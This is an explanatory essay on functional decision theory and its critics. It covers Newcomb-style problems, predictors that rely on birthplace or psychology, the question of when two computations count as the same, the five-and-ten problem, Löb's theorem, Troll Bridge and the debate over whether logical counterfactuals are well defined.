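Demski also described a setting in which this definition is precise, a one-player game drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. A player can look for the plan with the best average result from the start of the tree. Or she can require that her plan also be the best from every point she might reach, which game theorists call subgame optimality. The first method leads to the left box and the second to the right. Demski thinks that problems in this form can't be unfair. But the trees don't cover games with several players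 or uncertainty about mathematics. They also give no reason to judge a plan from the start once the player is past it.

Schwarz would instead compare how well the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. CDT generally wins by this measure, because an agent who already sees a bomb or a full box does better by following it. He concedes that he can't prove his test is the right one, and that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT in a world like ours. But he would rather build a causal theorist who cares about others, since she would cooperate with her twin without needing a new theory.

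One of FDT's defenders told Schwarz that thought experiments should work like automated tests for software. Each problem would become a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and the best theory would be the one that passes every test. Schwarz answered that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. Writing the problems as code would expose missing details, such as what the simulation in the Bomb sees, but the programmer would still have to choose whether the program starts before or after the bomb is in place.

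### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander's method of imposing a theory on a whole population also yields general results, which do not favor FDT. Sjölander assumes that people have accurate models of their situation and that their theory affects their utility only through their acts. CDT then does at least as well as EDT, and no theory does better than Sjölander's own "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to maximize her own utility rather than her population's average.

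Newcomb's problem violates the assumption about acts, because a person's theory may also affect the forecast. Personal decision theory and CDT both lead to two-boxing there, and they get the same score. Sjölander doesn't score FDT, but the paper also assumes that the forecast is the same for any two theories that lead everybody to the same act. Under that assumption, FDT scores the same as EDT, because both lead everybody to take one box.

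The paper doesn't discuss the Bomb, but the same method applies to it. With a life worth $1,000,000, the average losses are:

| | Everyone adopts the theory before the predictor examines them | People adopt the theory when they already see a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Theory that takes the left box | 10⁻¹⁸ dollars | $1,000,000 |
| Theory that takes the right box | $100 | $100 |

FDT wins by a wide margin in the first column and loses by a wider one in the second. To settle the dispute, Sjölander would need an argument for imposing the theory at one time rather than the other, which is what Demski and Schwarz disagree about. Sjölander would also need to decide which problems to include and how often each comes up, since a world with many Bomb cases may favor a different theory than a world with many blackmailers. The paper covers only single choices between two acts by people who don't affect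 each other, so it leaves out most of the group problems that FDT's defenders care about.

Scoring FDT also requires knowing what it recommends, which requires knowing which forecasts depend on the agent's decision function. That dependence is much less clear when the predictor has never simulated her.

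## Predicting from a home town, and when two computations are the same

Suppose a predictor simulates nobody and asks players only where they grew up. In the past, 90% of players from Perth took one box and 90% of players from Dover took both. She therefore fills box B for anyone from Perth, leaves it empty for anyone from Dover, and is right 90% of the time. MacAskill raised a similar case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both.

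If Eve knows only the predictor's success rate, she expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so she takes one. Fiona takes both boxes, as Carl does, because her graph has no arrow from *F* to the forecast. The predictor doesn't compute her decision function or anything like it, and she would have grown up in the same town whatever her function returned.

MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are like this. A predictor might go by how the player has acted before, or paint a box in the player's favorite color and expect the player to take it. If so, FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the problem that motivates it. Demski suggested that the theory's defenders could accept this. MacAskill answered that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

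The case for one-boxing weakens once the player learns the method. If Eve knows that she comes from Perth and that the predictor considers nothing else, she knows that box B is full and takes both boxes, as Fiona does. The two disagree only when the player doesn't know one of these facts. If Fiona doesn't know the method, she can't rule out that the forecast follows her function. Let *c* be the chance that it does. Her expected gain from one-boxing is then *c* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so she takes one box unless she is more than 99.9% sure that the forecast is independent of her function.

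A town's record can also depend on Fiona's function. Suppose the predictor fills box B if more than half of a town's earlier players took one box, and 90 out of 100 players from Perth did. If at least 40 of those 90 were running Fiona's function and it had returned two-boxing, at most 50 players would have taken one box, and box B would be empty. If the players were instead following a local custom, the record would have been the same whatever her function returned.

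### From a simulation to a birthplace

There are many ways of forecasting between a perfect simulation and a question about birthplace:

| How the predictor works | Does the forecast depend on *F*? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates the player exactly, as with Andy | Yes | The simulation runs the same function on the same inputs |
| Uses a shortcut that provably gives the same answer | Yes | Yudkowsky gives both computations one logical node |
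| Uses a statistical test that rarely errs | Yes, with some chance of error | Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the player's computation to the forecast |
| Forms a psychologist's impression | Disputed | Her model of the player's reasoning may be rough or missing |
| Asks for the player's home town | No, unless similar reasoners made the town's record | The player's upbringing does not depend on her function |

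Yudkowsky lets one node represent both a shortcut, such as Gauss's sum, and the slower method, because A and B are equally probable if A implies B and not-A implies not-B.

Yudkowsky's example of a statistical test is the Rabin-Miller test for prime numbers, which checks a number against a randomly chosen "base". A prime passes with every base, while a composite number passes with at most a quarter of them, so it has less than one chance in a million of passing ten independent checks. The result also depends on the random bases, so strictly the test does not compute the same function as an exact method, but its result clearly depends on whether the number is prime. Yudkowsky adds that the difference between a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and zero should rarely change anyone's choice. If dependence required exactly the same function, a predictor who made one mistake in 10¹⁰⁰ games would be treated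 the same as one who predicted from birthplaces.

The psychologist's prediction is harder to classify. Yudkowsky says he would be skeptical, but open to persuasion, if he heard of someone who could talk to a person for an hour and then predict their choice with 90% accuracy. Such a psychologist might work through the player's argument herself, so that part of her thinking repeats the player's. Or she might have noticed that people with a certain tone of voice take one box, which is no different from asking about a home town. Her prediction depends on *F* only if she would have formed a different impression had the player's reasoning led to a different choice.

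### Where the advice changes

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. He imagines a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking problem, that makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to be in box B. Fiona treats this as only a correlation and takes both boxes. In a second version, somebody examines the player for the condition and fills the box if she has it. MacAskill presumes that defenders of FDT will want to take one box here because someone is making a prediction. He asks why it should matter that the chain of causes includes a person.

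They can reply that it doesn't matter. The formula for FDT contains no special rule for people. The examiner looks at a condition that does not depend on *F*, so Fiona still takes both boxes.

MacAskill's other series of cases is more troubling. The condition becomes more complicated in tiny steps until it amounts to a predictor with a working model of the player. Fiona takes both boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end, so a tiny physical change somewhere in the series must reverse the advice.

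Any theory that compares expected values has a point where the preferred act changes. Eve switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, which is reasonable because the two acts are worth the same to her at that point. It would be strange, though, for the values themselves to jump. If the forecasts are always right and dependence is all or nothing, two-boxing would be better by $1,000 just before dependence begins, and one-boxing would be better by $999,000 just after. The values can change gradually if dependence comes in degrees, but a definition that requires two systems to compute the same function doesn't allow for degrees.

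### A calculator with extra minus signs

That definition also assumes that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes, which MacAskill doubts. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum. If people in its country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is right. In his view, it is equally arbitrary whether a predictor's simulation runs the player's algorithm, so FDT recommends one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

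The calculator example alone doesn't establish this. An observer who knows how both machines work can infer either display from the other, whatever their users mean by the sign. By Yudkowsky's rule, both displays can depend on the same logical node. A simulation might also print "both boxes" exactly when the player would take one. If the predictor knows this, her forecast depends on *F* as closely as before. The simulation doesn't have to use Fiona's notation, as long as its output would be different if hers were.

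The more general problem, MacAskill says, is that one physical process can match many computations, because on most accounts a process computes something if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states. He supposes that some part of the US economy happens to match FDT's algorithm. Setting *F* to a different output would then change the economy as well as the forecast, and Fiona would have to consider both when choosing between the boxes.

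One possible reply is to count only mappings that somebody could use to learn something. An observer can learn something about the display on Neptune from the one in Mongolia. Nobody could learn Fiona's choice from the economy in this way, because they would have to work through her reasoning to find the mapping. But whether two systems share a node would then depend on what the person drawing the graph knows, so two people could correctly draw different graphs of the same problem.

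### The same algorithm or the same function

Computer scientists have similar difficulty deciding when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argued that no precise definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, the version that uses division produces the remainders 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The version that uses subtraction goes from 48 and 18 to 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. Most mathematicians would call both "the Euclidean algorithm", though Euclid described subtraction and people now usually describe division. But the subtraction version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned division can carry it out.

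Blass and colleagues hold that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose. Someone who has to run a program cares about its speed and memory, while a mathematician who wants to extend the method cares about the idea behind it. Even for one person with one purpose, each algorithm in a series may count as the same as the next while the first and last are different. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, putting each stack in order by inspection, and merging the stacks. If every stack holds one paper, this is mergesort. If one stack holds all the papers, it is insertion sort. These are different algorithms, but a small change in the size of the stacks never seems to turn one algorithm into another. MacAskill's series of predictors has the same structure.

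Other computer scientists have proposed definitions anyway. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program takes. Two differently written programs can then express the same algorithm. This definition is precise, but Blass and colleagues would expect it to suit only some purposes.

FDT avoids much of this trouble because it requires only that two programs compute the same *function*. Both versions of Euclid's method return 6 for 48 and 18, and Fiona can treat them as interchangeable. But no general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function, so an agent can't always know which systems depend on her function.

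*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) defines a distance between programs, but it doesn't supply the missing degrees of likeness. It compares only programs that agree on every input, and Fiona needs to know how to treat another agent whose function agrees with hers on *most* inputs. The metric considers chains of transformations that turn one program into another without ever changing what the program computes. Each chain is rated by the complexity of its most complex transformation, and the distance is the lowest rating of any chain. For any function defined on infinitely many inputs, this distance can't be approximated, even with a hypothetical device that could determine which programs eventually halt.

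### A digit of pi

Yudkowsky had a looser account of dependence, in which the two computations need not be the same function. He told Gary Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing various outputs for the second lets us infer something new about the output of the first. Drescher replied with a counterexample, which he posted on LessWrong as *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010).

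In his example, both boxes are transparent. An infallible simulator works out whether the player would take one box on seeing $1,000,000 in box B. A separate program works out whether a certain digit of pi is zero. The digit is so far along that the player can only give it a 10% chance of being zero. The predictor fills box B if the player would take one box or the digit is zero, but not both. The player knows all this and sees the million.

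She can infer that the digit is not zero if she takes one box, and that it is zero if she takes both. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on her decision. If she has also bet on the digit and will win a billion dollars if it is zero, then under TDT she should take both boxes to win the bet. That is plainly wrong, since she has no influence over pi. The same mistake is easy to make with the termite letter.

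An agent who holds the chance of a zero at 10%, and who would take both boxes if box B were empty, gets these averages:

- One box when box B is full: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100
- Both boxes when box B is full: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The bet adds an average of $100 million to both, so it shouldn't affect her choice.

Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was unfinished here and suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true, so that a graph could include them all. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical knowledge differently if it came from observing something physical. The player learned of the connection between her choice and the digit by looking at a box, so the graph should have arrows to the box from both her decision and the digit. Setting her decision then changes what is in the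 box but not the digit.

Drescher doubted that anyone can separate reasoning from observation in this way. Someone who reads the output of a theorem-proving program learns some mathematics by observing a computer. And if the predictor calculates from the laws of physics that box B will be full and tells the player, she can connect her choice to the digit without seeing the money.

Yudkowsky found that his repair also handled another case. A truthful predictor says that the player will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma as "Agent X", which is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The predictor learned this by working out both moves and comparing them. If the player cooperated, the paper would still have "Defect" written on it, so she should defect. Some readers objected that if the predictor's statement is true, either both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is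 better. This is a good argument when Agent X might be a copy of the player, but her choice can't change what is written on the paper.

Yudkowsky tentatively proposed that a decision controls something else only if the connection between them doesn't depend on someone having already computed the decision. A player who reads two programs and sees that they must give the same result, without knowing what it is, can treat them as one, but hearing that two finished results happen to match isn't enough. Yudkowsky remarked that without such a rule, an agent's decision would be tied to unrelated things such as the price of fish.

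### Similar agents who are not copies

FDT also applies to people who aren't exact copies of each other, though exact copies are the easiest case. In Yudkowsky's discussion of the gum problem, Mary works out whether chewing gum would be best for Mary, and Norman works out whether it would be best for Norman. Their calculations become the same once "I" replaces each name, so Yudkowsky represents them with one shared node. Two people's other differences don't matter if they reason alike about the question at hand.

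The outcome is less clear when the reasoning itself differs slightly. Kollin (2022) argued in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that FDT agents then fail to cooperate. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they only approximate the theory, each in a different way. Their approximations are different functions, which Kollin represents as separate logical nodes, both downstream of a third node for what the ideal theory recommends. An agent who sets the output of her own node doesn't change the other agent's, so defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the other does, and both defect.

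Kollin prefers an evidential version of the theory, in which the agent conditions on her output instead of intervening on it. Suppose neither agent knows what the ideal theory recommends and both give the two answers equal chances. Each reproduces the ideal answer 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They then act alike in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. With the payoffs of the copy dilemma, the evidential agent expects:

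- Cooperate: 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000
- Defect: 0.82 × $1,000 + 0.18 × $1,001,000 = $181,000

She cooperates, but only while she is unsure of the ideal answer. If she knew it, she would learn nothing more about the other agent from her own act, and she would defect. Kollin therefore assumes that the agents lack this knowledge.

The 2017 formula makes the difficulty worse than Kollin's argument requires. Because *F* is specific to one agent's exact inputs, two perfect followers of FDT who disagree about the price of bread have different variables, and only the person who draws the graph can connect them.

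One reply Kollin considers is that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. He thinks this is too unlikely to matter because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. But with the copy dilemma's payoffs, a chance just above 0.1% is enough to matter. His answer is stronger with payoffs like Hofstadter's, which require a chance of at least a third.

Another reply is that both agents may follow the ideal theory exactly in simple cases, such as a standard prisoner's dilemma. Kollin objects that they would have to agree precisely on which cases those are, because each of his nodes stands for a whole table of situations and acts. That requirement seems too strong, because if a node stands for the answer in one situation, two agents can share it while disagreeing about other situations.

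An agent might also pretend to be the ideal theory, since the other agent's approximation depends on that theory. Kollin replies that each agent would then expect the other to cooperate, see a chance to exploit this, and defect.

A reader of Kollin's post argued that Kollin takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. On this view, people add these nodes to build a useful model of what happens when they decide, and different agents may need different models. An agent could then draw an arrow from her decision to a similar agent's decision, as Yudkowsky did for predictors who sometimes err. But Yudkowsky's reason for that arrow's direction doesn't apply to agents who merely resemble each other. Levinstein and Soares wrote that the twin might run "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, but they did not explain why an approximation is enough.

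To account for partial similarity, FDT would need a way to calculate two probabilities. Let *m* and *n* be the probabilities that the other agent cooperates if the agent's function returns "cooperate" and "defect", respectively. In the copy dilemma, cooperating is worth *m* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth *n* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so cooperating is better if *m* − *n* exceeds 0.1%. For an exact copy, *m* − *n* is 1. CDT sets it to zero for anyone the agent can't influence, and EDT takes it from the correlation, which gives 64% in the example above. FDT has no general way to calculate it for a similar agent. One approach would be to find a reasoning step that both agents share and set its result instead of the final output. But someone would have to specify which step that is and how often each agent's final choice follows from it.

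The same question arises about one agent's choices in different problems. Schwarz asks what Fiona should assume about her function's outputs in other problems when she supposes that it returns something different in the one she faces. He points out that if she can't hold those outputs fixed, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

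## Five dollars or ten, and what would follow if a function gave another output

It is hard to suppose that an agent's decision function returned a different output, even when nobody predicts or resembles the agent. Suppose a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the agent may take one. The agent is a program that can read its own source code, prove theorems about it, and wants as much money as possible. It should obviously take the $10. Researchers at MIRI found that a natural design for such a program takes the $5 instead because of a valid proof. They call this the five-and-ten problem.

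### A valid proof for the wrong bill

Call the agent's program A, and let U be a program that describes its world. U returns 5 if A returns 5, and returns 10 if A returns 10. A works as follows:

- It searches for a long but limited time for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns *x*, and if A returns 10 then U returns *y*".
- If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it returns 5.
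- Otherwise it returns 10.

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe any program's behavior. The design looks safe because A takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better.

The trouble comes from how logic treats the word "if". "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If A returns 5, then "if A returns 10 then U returns 0" and "if A returns 10 then U returns a million" are both true.

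Let S be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". Then:

1. Suppose S has a proof short enough for A to find.
2. A finds it, or another proof with *x* greater than *y*, and returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of S is true. A does not return 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.

Arithmetic can carry out this short argument. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. His proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S", which refers to itself much as a quine does. Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic can prove both what L asserts and that L is provable, so it can prove S. By step 4, S is true if it is provable, so S is true. So if L is provable, then S, which is what L asserts. Arithmetic has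 therefore proved L, which means L is provable, and S follows.

Given enough time, A finds a proof with *x* greater than *y* and takes the $5. Checking the proof would reveal no mistake, because S is true. A will never see a counterexample, since that would require taking the $10. With less time, A might have found no such proof and taken the $10, so in this case more reasoning makes the agent poorer.

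A mistakenly treated a sentence as information about what the $10 is worth, when the sentence is true only because A never takes the $10. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a related distinction with a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If someone took the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *were* to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer. An agent needs to know what would happen if it took each option, but A's search finds only sentences about what does happen.

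### Drescher's numbered acts

Gary Drescher describes an agent for whom each act is worth its own number. It can reach false conclusions even without using Löb's theorem. Having already found that act 7 is worth 7, the agent infers that if it took act 6, that act would be worth at least 7. But it can also work out that act 6 is worth 6. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it could conclude that act 6 would be worth 1,000. If the agent examined its acts from the lowest number up, it would avoid this error, because it would infer only that act 7 was worth at least 6, which is true.

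Yudkowsky blocked the inference by intervening on the output, and suggested that this may also stop the formula from regressing forever as it tries to model its own output. Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the mistake. In his reply to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he said he had meant the example to show, more generally, that anyone who asks "what if?" must specify what to hold fixed, and that each way of doing so gives "if" a different meaning. TDT supplies one such meaning, but someone still has to argue that it is the right one for making choices.

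### A technical difficulty or an open problem

A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would be the case if a computation had a different output. FDT needs one for every act that the agent does not take. Philosophers usually evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which its supposition holds. No possible world contains a function that returns something other than what it returns, so this account counts every such statement as true. It would be true that Fiona would get $1,001,000 if *F* were "both boxes", and also true that she would get nothing. She could not use these statements to rank her options, just as A could not rank the two bills.

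Yudkowsky and Soares call this lack of an account the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably from claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that Fiona only has to ask how a particular forecast would change if her function returned something else, rather than handle every impossible supposition, and that people can already, to some extent, notice when others are predicting them and take this into account.

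This shows that useful rules of thumb exist, but the comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians who suppose that a conjecture is false are usually looking for a contradiction, and they stop when they find one. An agent has to suppose a false output without reaching a contradiction, however long it thinks. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, calls the danger of reaching one "outthinking the counterfactual". A's search for proofs is an example.

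Soares and Fallenstein raise an even earlier question, how to list the acts that a deterministic program could have taken. They mention a genetic algorithm that would have evolved an oscillating circuit in simulation. When researchers ran it on real hardware, it instead used the tracks on its motherboard as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. No one would have thought to list that as an available act. Soares and Fallenstein set this question aside and focus on how to evaluate acts once they are listed.

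### Supplying the graph from outside

The published formula for FDT relies on a graph that somebody provides. In the graph for the two bills, one arrow runs from *F* to the act and another from the act to the money. Setting *F* to "$5" gives $5, and setting it to "$10" gives $10, so Fiona takes the $10. She can't prove S, because the graph doesn't contain her source code.

*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) uses a parable to show why it helps to leave things out of a simulation. A deterministic robot delivers pizza in the asteroid belt by launching it. It promises the shortest route but takes one that lasts an hour. The customer simulates another launch that would have taken 15 minutes. The robot tells the court that this route would have taken six hours, and that only a simulation of the whole station, including the robot's own programming,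 is realistic. In such a simulation the robot never launches on the other route, so nobody can refute its six-hour claim. The judge accepts the customer's simulation, which covers only the pizza's flight. Other robots have tried the full simulation, but it includes them starting a simulation, in which they start another, until the memory runs out.

The writer ends by asking whether a simulation could be complete and still be useful for planning. That question becomes pressing for FDT when there is a predictor. The judge could leave the robot out because a pizza's flight does not depend on how the robot reasons, but a forecast of Fiona's choice does depend on how she reasons. Her graph must therefore represent her reasoning well enough to show what depends on it, but not so fully that it contradicts the supposition.

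*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* tried to build such a graph from logic, with propositions as nodes and inferences as edges. Its author concedes that the scheme is not workable as it stands, because one inference can need several premises and the same proposition can be inferred in several ways. For example, if someone sets 6288 + 1048 to 7337, calculating 1048 + 6288 still gives 7336, so the change has not reached everything it should.

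Another approach is to edit U, the program that describes the world. The editor replaces A's code with "return 10" wherever it appears, runs the result, and then does the same with "return 5". This involves no false mathematics, because the edited program is a different program. It solves the case of the two bills, and it solves Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs an exact copy of A. It fails if the predictor runs a rewritten version of A that gives the same answers, because the editor may not recognize it. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, another LessWrong post, accepts that identifying what implements a given function is a deep and unsolved problem, but replies that FDT already had this problem.

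### Searching for proofs in order

A program can avoid the spurious proof by searching in a different order. In the kind of design associated with Soares and Fallenstein's paper, the program starts with the best outcome and works down. For each outcome, it looks for a proof that some act leads to it, and performs the first act for which it finds one.

With the two bills, the program first considers $10. It quickly proves from U's code that "if A returns 10 then U returns 10", and takes the $10. It cannot be misled by a proof that "if A returns 5 then U returns 10". If it found one, it would take the $5 and get $5, which would make the sentence false. Arithmetic would then have proved a falsehood, which is impossible if its axioms are true. When the program acts on such a sentence, it performs the act named in the first half, so the sentence cannot be true merely because that half is false.

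The same method leads to one-boxing against a predictor who runs the program's own code. The program finds no proof of any way to get $1,001,000, and then proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000. It also cooperates with an exact copy of itself, and related proofs let some programs cooperate with programs that are not copies. None of this requires a logical counterfactual, because the program looks only for an act that guarantees a good result and never works out what the other act would have brought.

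Guarantees are often unavailable. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, neither prize is guaranteed. The program could treat a 99% chance of $1,000,000 as an outcome and look for a proof about that, but someone would have to give it a world program that includes the chance. If the prediction is a psychologist's impression of the program, it has no code, so the program takes the default act its designer chose.

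Another repair keeps the original program but adds a rule known on LessWrong as "playing chicken with the universe". If A finds a proof that it will not take a certain bill, it takes that bill at once. If A proved S, it could use the code of U to prove that it does not return 10, since U would otherwise return both 0 and 10. A would find this proof and return 10, so arithmetic would be inconsistent. Therefore, if arithmetic is consistent and A's search under this rule is long enough, A will never prove S. The rule works by preventing A from working out its choice before it chooses.

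### Probabilities and exploration

An agent can also estimate probabilities instead of requiring proofs. With the logical induction algorithm, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, it can estimate how much money it will get given that it returns 5, and how much given that it returns 10.

These estimates are reliable only for acts that the agent sometimes takes. If it becomes sure that the $10 is worthless, it never takes the $10 and never loses a bet about it, so nothing corrects the belief. The usual remedy is exploration, which means acting at random on a small fraction of occasions. An agent that explores on 2% of occasions, and picks each bill half the time when it does, learns that the $10 is worth $10. It then averages 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5, or $9.95.

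But exploration shows the agent what happens when it acts at random, which may differ from what happens when it chooses. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor can't foresee the agent's random choices and predicts only its deliberate ones. An agent that normally takes one box finds that it gets $1,001,000 whenever it takes both at random, so it switches to taking both. The predictor then leaves box B empty. The agent now gets nothing when it takes one box at random and $1,000 when it takes both, so it has no reason to switch back. The probabilities are well defined and the agent has correctly learned what its random acts lead to, but it still ends up with $1,000.

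### Conditioning on the output

The evidential version of FDT, which Kollin prefers for agents who reason almost alike, replaces the intervention with conditioning:

- argmaxₐ E(V | *F* = *a*)

While Fiona is deliberating, she doesn't know what her function returns, so each output has some probability and she can now ask what it would indicate without supposing anything impossible.

The evidential version differs from EDT because the agent conditions on the output of her function and keeps her prior beliefs about everything else, so she refuses to pay when she gets the termite letter. In Drescher's example with a digit of pi, the chance that the digit is zero stays at 10% because she has not conditioned on seeing the full box.

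But it brings back the problem of the numbered acts, because returning 6 would be evidence that act 6 was better than act 7. The agent can avoid this inference if she is certain what each act is worth, but then she may also be certain which act she will take, and the formula is undefined for the other acts.

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, identifies a problem that affects ordinary FDT too. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first waking. At each waking, they offer her a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she loses an average of 50 cents per experiment (0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3).

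Many people think that on waking she should consider tails twice as likely as heads, since tails leads to twice as many wakings. If she also reasons that her choice settles both bets after tails, she calculates an expected gain of 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, and accepts the bet. She has counted the extra waking twice, so she would risk up to $4 to win $1 when the fair limit is $2.

The patch is to avoid raising the probability of tails on waking. The post adopts it for lack of a better one but calls it philosophically suspicious. The patch also requires a sharp line between a logical argument the agent evaluates internally and a result it reads from an external calculator. Drescher had doubted, in his exchange with Yudkowsky about the digit of pi, that anyone can draw that line.

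### Letting the source code vary

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, argued in 2020 for giving up logical counterfactuals and offered two replacements. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is "A" and then takes act X. It later tries to say that it could have taken act Y. But code "A" returns X given what the robot had seen, so a world in which it returns Y is incoherent.

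On one of Taylor's replacements, there is no fact about what would have happened. Like the proof-searching programs, the robot can use sentences such as "if I take X, then Q" only while it doesn't know what it will do. Once it knows, every such sentence about the other act is true, so none of them is useful. An observer with more computing power may already know the robot's choice, so the two can disagree about whether it chose well, with no neutral standard to appeal to.

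On the other replacement, the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot's policy were to take Y on reading that its code is "A", its code would have been something else, perhaps "B", and it would have read "B". The supposition is now false but possible, since a robot could have different code.

This handles the choice between the two bills, since a program with different code could have taken the $10. But it has the same trouble with copies as Kocurek's looser reading of *F*. To get cooperation, we have to add that both programs depend on one policy, which is what an arrow from *F* to the twin was meant to express.

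### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem tests whether agents with these repairs would choose sensibly. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 to an agent, and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Almost everyone thinks arithmetic is consistent, so the agent should cross.

Suppose the agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing is worth more than staying. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason as follows:

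1. Suppose B is provable and the agent crosses anyway.
2. It crossed because it also proved that crossing is worth more than 0.
3. Those two proofs together imply that the agent does not cross. But it does cross, and arithmetic can verify the result of any program that finishes. So arithmetic proves both that it crosses and that it does not.
4. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if B is provable, B is true.
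5. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent proves that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it stays where it is. B is true, because the agent never crosses.

Searching for proofs in order doesn't help. The program first looks for a proof that crossing is worth 10, which doesn't exist if arithmetic is consistent, and then finds a proof that staying is worth 0. The chicken rule doesn't help either, since an agent that crossed because it had proved it would not cross would also have shown arithmetic to be inconsistent. An agent that conditions on crossing after proving B expects an explosion.

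Fiona's graph gives the sensible answer because it has no arrow from *F* to the consistency of arithmetic. When she sets *F* to "cross", the troll does nothing and she gets 10. But a person left out that arrow. An automatic method for drawing the graph would have to leave it out despite a valid proof that crossing implies inconsistency. An agent that imagines having different source code may also cross, since other programs would cross for ordinary reasons, but only if it uses those programs to model what crossing involves.

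### An argument that there is nothing to define

*A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, October 2026) is the most direct attack on logical counterfactuals. The title refers to a fable in which mice agree that the cat should wear a bell, then find that none of them can put it on. The argument addresses the formula published in 2017 and does not cover TDT, UDT or evidential versions.

jessicata begins with a mathematical theory such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The theory must be consistent, and it must be able to verify the results of programs. If a program halts on some input, the theory proves that it halts, and if the program returns a certain value, the theory proves that too. Peano arithmetic meets these conditions.

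A *computational logical counterfactual* supposes something false about whether a program halts or what it returns. The most important case for FDT is when the agent supposes that a program returns one value but it actually returns another. A supposition also counts if it provably and obviously implies such a falsehood. The word "obviously" is needed because a theory can prove anything from a sentence it refutes, so every refutable sentence would otherwise qualify.

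One objection to FDT is that its formula relies on computational logical counterfactuals, because it sets *F* to outputs that the function does not return. According to this objection, no such counterfactuals exist, because the question of what would follow from a false output is not well posed. FDT would therefore be ill-defined, and nobody could formalize it adequately.

jessicata first defends something weaker, which is that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and philosophical in any case. Yudkowsky and Soares had left room for this, since they wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could construct the graph satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. The stronger claim, that the problem is ill-posed, is jessicata's own opinion.

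Addition shows why "technical" seems the wrong word. Any theory that meets jessicata's conditions proves that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, so anyone who supposes that it is 7337 must give up some other part of arithmetic to avoid a contradiction. If they change only 8 + 8, then 6288 + 1049 is still 7337, but if they keep the rule that adding one more raises the total by one, it becomes 7338. More calculation can't settle which part to give up, since it only confirms the true sum. Similarly, if one supposes that *F* gives another output, whether a friend who reasons almost as Fiona does would also change her mind depends on which step of Fiona's reasoning one imagines coming out differently.

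A comment on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* observes that an agent who refuses to update on a coin toss can appeal to a view on which the other possible worlds are real, but that it is much less clear what view of reality would support counterfactuals about logic.

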